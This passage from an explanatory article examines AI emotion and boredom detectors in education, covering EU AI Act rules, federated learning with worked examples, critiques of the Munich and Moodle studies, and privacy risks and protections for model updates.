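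An amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), could also help disabled students. It lets the companies and institutions that run AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A university could rely on this to compare how often proctoring software flags students with and without disabilities. Nobody appears to have published such an audit.

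### Delays and enforcement

The same amendment, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules for education by 16 months but left the ban on inferring emotions alone. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | The rules for enforcing the ban |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for education and emotion recognition |
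| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market before December 2027 are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. If a private university buys proctoring software in November 2027 and the design stays much the same, the rules may never apply to that software. A public university in the same position has until August 2030 to comply. Software companies often update their products, so the rules will probably apply to many systems sooner, though there may be disputes about which changes are significant.

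There was almost no public enforcement of the ban in its first 18 months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (20 May 2026) explains that the rules for enforcing it would apply only from August 2026 and that countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. National governments told the Commission that they had little practical experience from which to judge the ban. By early December 2026, regulators had had only four months to use their powers.

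In a consultation that drew 547 responses, many of the suggestions about biometrics were for a broader ban on emotion recognition, for example in migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one, saying it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient, but such evidence could hardly have existed because those rules weren't yet in force.

In the meantime, a student who objects to a boredom detector can also complain to a data protection authority under the GDPR, as the Austrian student did about Microsoft. The student wouldn't have to prove that boredom is an emotion, and these authorities have enforced the regulation since 2018.

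## Keeping the video on the student's own device

Some researchers want to estimate engagement without collecting video of students. The student's laptop or phone analyses the camera picture, and the video never reaches the school or the company. IntelliEye worked this way, but it only followed fixed rules. A detector that learns from examples needs data from many students, and developers usually gather that data in one place. Federated learning avoids this by training a shared model on many devices, which send model updates instead of raw data.

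Two recent systems keep the video on the student's own device. *Safeguarding Privacy* (Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of mind wandering, disengagement and boredom designed at the Technical University of Munich. *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) describes an emotion detector built into Moodle, a widely used learning platform.

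### How federated learning works

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, with phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. A central server sends the current model to a group of devices.
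2. Each device trains the model on its own data, which changes the weights.
3. Each device sends its new weights, or just the changes, back to the server.
4. The server averages them into a new shared model and starts the next round.

The average gives more influence to devices with more data:

*w* = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the weight that device *k* sends back, *nₖ* is the number of examples on that device, and *n* is the total number of examples.

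Suppose one weight in the model is 0.50, and three students' laptops train it:

| Laptop | Video clips | New weight | Clips × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 0.40 | 24 |
| C | 40 | 0.80 | 32 |
| Total | 200 | | 116 |

The new shared weight is 116/200, or 0.58, and the server never received a clip. Gutiérrez and colleagues also call their method a weighted average, but the formula they print weights every device equally, which would give 0.60.

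During training, the student's laptop sends model updates off the device. Once the system is in use, the laptop can work out the label "bored" without an internet connection, and whoever designs the system decides whether to send that label to anyone.

| | Munich design | Moodle system |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the device in training | Model weights | Encrypted model updates |
| Leaves the device in use | Nothing, if only the student sees the result | Emotion results for a teacher's dashboard |
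| Already on a server | Nothing | Forum posts, assignments and exam answers |

### The Munich detector

Bodonhelyi and colleagues used five existing datasets, with videos of 433 people. In three, people had reported when their minds wandered as they read or watched lectures. The researchers used the other two, EngageNet and DAiSEE, for disengagement and boredom. Software turned each ten-second clip into gaze measurements and features from EmoNet, a network built to recognise emotions. The researchers tested the detectors on people who were not in the training data.

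The table shows F1 scores for the standard averaging method, one of six tested. F1 balances missed cases against false flags on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the score a program would get by flagging every clip, calculated from the number of positive clips in each federated test set.

| What the detector looks for | People tested | Central model | Federated model | Flagging every clip |
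|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind wandering, Colorado | 13 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 45.6 |
| Mind wandering, Korea | 3 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Mind wandering, Germany | 8 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 58.0 |
| Disengagement, EngageNet | 16 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| Boredom, DAiSEE | 12 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 25.3 |

The results suggest that leaving the data on separate devices need not reduce accuracy much. The federated model beat the central one on four of the five datasets, but the gaps were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. On the Colorado data, a different central method scored 48.1, higher than any federated method.

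But accuracy was low to begin with. On the German data, flagging everyone all the time would have scored higher than the federated detector. About 84% of its boredom flags were false. Given one clip of a bored student and one of a student who wasn't bored, it gave the bored student the higher score only about 55% of the time. The ASSISTments detector reached 63% using only clicks and answers, although on different students. Bodonhelyi and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could distract learners and that the detector needs to improve before anyone deploys it.

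The study was also a simulation. All the recordings were on a central server, and the software treated each person as a separate device. This is a sensible way to compare accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the design protects privacy.

### The Moodle detector and the rise in grades

Gutiérrez and colleagues tested their system on 150 students, aged 18 to 25, at a university technology faculty in Ecuador. The students used their own phones, tablets and laptops. The system analyzed their faces for emotions such as happiness and anger, their voices for stress or boredom, and their written work for signs of anxiety or motivation, using a separate model for each. The models were first trained on public datasets, including recordings of professional actors, and then adapted to the students on their devices.

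The researchers report that 87% of the system's labels were correct and that it found 85% of cases. They list 90% and 88% for DeepFace, a central system that analyses faces. In their own comparison, central training did slightly better on every emotion, with the largest gaps for anxiety and frustration.

These figures are far better than the Munich ones, but it is unclear how the researchers established what students felt. Two educational psychologists checked 120 of the system's labels against students' behaviour and writing, and agreed with 85% of the happiness labels and about 70% of the anxiety labels.

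The researchers compared a semester before the system with a semester after it. They reported that the average participation score rose by 15%, from 67.5% to 77.6%, and the average grade by 12%, from 71.2% to 79.7%.

Gutiérrez and colleagues report no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the software. They also ran no significance tests. They admit that the comparison can't establish a cause, but they still present the rises as the system's impact in their conclusion.

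Other explanations are possible. Students may have taken easier courses in the second semester, or had more lenient markers. If weaker students dropped out in between, the average would rise without anyone improving. Participation included requests for feedback, which a new feedback tool would encourage. Teachers also used the stress reports to adjust workloads during midterms. If lighter work raised grades, that would be an effect of the system, but it wouldn't show that students learned more.

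The researchers also found that students labelled as motivated averaged 85%, while those labelled as frustrated averaged 65%. This may only mean that students who do well feel better about their courses. The link may also be partly circular, because the system checked its emotion labels against later changes in students' participation or grades.

A fairer test would give the software to randomly chosen classes and ordinary feedback messages to others. The same examiners could then mark both groups without knowing who had used it.

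### What model updates can reveal

A model update depends on the data used in training, so it carries some information about the student. The original paper by McMahan and colleagues gives the example of a simple model that records which words appear in a text. Its update can show exactly which words the user typed. This matters for the Moodle system, which trains on students' writing as well as their faces.

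An attacker can try to recover pictures through "gradient inversion". The attacker starts with a random picture, calculates the update it would have produced, and keeps changing the picture until that update matches the real one. If this works, the final picture resembles the student's. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that recover large batches of data or combine information from several rounds.

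How realistic this attack is depends on the system. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested it on modern image models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and found that rebuilding pictures was improbable, even when an update came from a single picture. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but they did try to strengthen the attack before reaching this conclusion.

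Their conclusion assumes that the server follows the rules and only studies what it receives. It doesn't cover a server that alters the model to extract more information, or an attacker who already has a good model of what the pictures look like. A company that supplies a school's software and runs the server could alter the model. The Munich detector, however, trains on measurements instead of pictures, so an attacker might recover only a student's eye movements and expression features.

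An attacker may not need the recording to learn about a student. *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition in Federated Learning Settings* (2021) showed that model updates from a voice-based emotion detector can reveal the speaker's gender. In *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), the attack was right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A student's gender is seldom a secret, but an attacker could try the same method to infer whether a student has a disability.

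Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, the regulator in the Skellefteå case, concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive information. The providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

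### Hiding the updates

The Moodle system encrypts updates on their way to the server, which stops outsiders from reading them, but the server can still read them because it has to decrypt them to calculate the average.

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server as well. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. The basic idea is that each pair of devices shares a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts, so that it cancels out in the sum.

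In the earlier example, laptops A, B and C need to send 60, 24 and 32. Suppose A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 35.

| Laptop | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 + 50 + 20 | 130 |
| B | 24 − 50 + 35 | 9 |
| C | 32 − 20 − 35 | −23 |
| Sum | | 116 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the same total of 116 and the model loses essentially no accuracy. This requires extra communication, and the devices need a way to recover if one loses its connection halfway through. The total can still reveal something about a small group. For example, the server could work out C's number if A and B shared theirs with it.

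Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn even from the total. The device, or the server, caps the size of each update and adds random noise. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls how much:

P(result with the student's data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it)

With ε = 0.1, including a student can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so the result reveals very little about that student. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. Many practical versions of differential privacy also allow a small chance of exceeding the limit.

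More noise gives more privacy but makes the model worse, especially when few laptops take part. Suppose each laptop adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its weight, and the server counts all laptops equally. With three laptops, the noise in the average is 0.3/√3, or about 0.17, while training was supposed to move the weight by only 0.08. With 3,000 laptops, the noise falls to about 0.005. A large company could therefore use this protection with less damage to its model than a single school could.

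In the 2022 voice experiment, adding noise with ε = 25 made the gender attack barely better than guessing when the attacker saw only one update, with little loss of model accuracy. But at ε = 25 the formal privacy limit is a factor of about 70 billion, which guarantees almost no protection against a better attack. In the 2021 experiment, stronger protection made the emotion detector less useful.

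The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), advises developers to add techniques such as secure aggregation and differential privacy if a risk assessment shows that model updates might expose people. Bodonhelyi and colleagues leave both techniques to future work, and Gutiérrez and colleagues mention neither in their account of the Moodle system.

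### What local processing leaves unsolved

Local processing helps most with excess collection. An intruder who broke into the company's server, as one did at PowerSchool, would find no videos of students. *Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and its EU counterpart, also states that one breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. But individual devices may be easier to break into, because their owners usually know less about security than a company does. The camera still films the student's bedroom, and the Moodle system also uses a microphone and written work.

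Keeping the video on the student's device does not correct wrong inferences, and may make them harder to notice. In one test on DAiSEE, the Munich team's central model identified 82% of the clips of bored students who wore glasses, but only 13% of the clips of bored students who didn't. After the researchers added information about glasses, the rates were 70% with glasses and 77% without. The test covered just 12 people, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the researchers could find and reduce the gap only because they had everyone's video in one place. A company that never sees the video would need students to volunteer for such a check.

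Nobody can run a new detector on old videos that no longer exist, which limits reuse. But the company can send a new detector to the laptop as easily as an update to the old one. A student who accepted a boredom detector might later be running one that looks for signs of ADHD.

Disclosure depends on who receives the result, and the Moodle system reveals more than Gutiérrez and colleagues describe. They say that teachers see only anonymous class patterns, but their sample screen shows an instructor one student's forum post, the emotion detected in it, such as anxiety, and a confidence score. An instructor who can open the forum could probably find out who wrote the post. The researchers also plotted each student's grades against that student's main emotion, so they must have had individual emotion labels outside the students' devices.

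Keeping the video on the device doesn't make consent any freer either. The Ecuadorian students gave explicit consent, and the researchers promised to delete the data of any who withdrew it. But deleting a student's files doesn't remove the effect of updates already added to the shared model. And if a school requires the software, a student who dislikes the camera still depends on the same teacher for grades, wherever the video is processed.

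### Whether the EU ban still applies

Running the software on a student's laptop does not exempt it from the EU's ban on inferring emotions in education, because none of the ban's conditions depends on where the processing happens. The school still uses results from software that analyses the student's face.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues argue instead that their detector doesn't perform explicit emotion recognition, because it uses only internal features from EmoNet without generating an emotion label. This is a reasonable defence of the mind-wandering version, since it is disputed whether attention counts as an emotion. But it is a poor defence of the boredom version, because that detector outputs "bored", which the European Commission treats as an emotion, and it hardly matters whether an earlier step also produced a label.

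A European school that required the Moodle system would find it harder to comply with the ban, because the system infers emotions such as stress and anger from faces and voices. Probably only its analysis of written work would fall outside the ban.

The AEPD stresses that a provider is still subject to data protection law, including the GDPR, when personal data is processed on separate devices. The provider can't assume that model updates are anonymous and has to check this case by case.

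### Who should see the result

Developers can protect students more by changing who sees the result than by changing where the training happens.

| Design | Needs a camera? | Who learns about an individual student? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees each student's label | Yes | The teacher, and perhaps the company | Exposes feelings, or wrong guesses about them |
| Only the student sees the result | Yes | Nobody else | False alarms interrupt the student |
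| Teacher sees a class total | Yes | Nobody, if the class is large and the devices hide individual results | The total may say little |
| Student asks for help | No | Whoever the student asks | Misses students who don't notice a problem or don't want to ask |

Bodonhelyi and colleagues suggest the second design. When the software detects mind wandering, an assistant could summarise the last two minutes of the lecture or invite the student to ask a language model a question. A false alarm would take a few seconds of the student's time and would not go on a record. Eye-Mind Reader helped readers in a similar way.

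However, if the assistant runs on a company's server, the company can tell from each automatic request for a summary when the software flagged the student's mind as wandering. The company could avoid this by preparing the summaries beforehand and sending them with the video.

Class totals can protect individuals well. With secure aggregation, thirty laptops could report that nine students seem confused without revealing which nine. But the software would have to withhold any total that reveals information about individual students, as some head-up rates can.

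A class total is useful only if the detector can tell bored students from the others. The Munich boredom detector flagged about 67% of bored clips and about 59% of the others. In a class of 30, it would flag about 18 students on average if three were bored and about 19 if 15 were bored, so a teacher could not tell the two classes apart from their totals.

A help button lets students choose whether to disclose a problem, and it needs no detector. The Melbourne students preferred private hints without any sensing. A teacher could also receive an anonymous count of how many students pressed the button. Shy students may still not press it. The best argument for a detector is that students whose minds have wandered may not realise there is anything to report. A short question after each part of the video they are watching would also reveal some of those lapses, and they could answer it with the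 camera covered.
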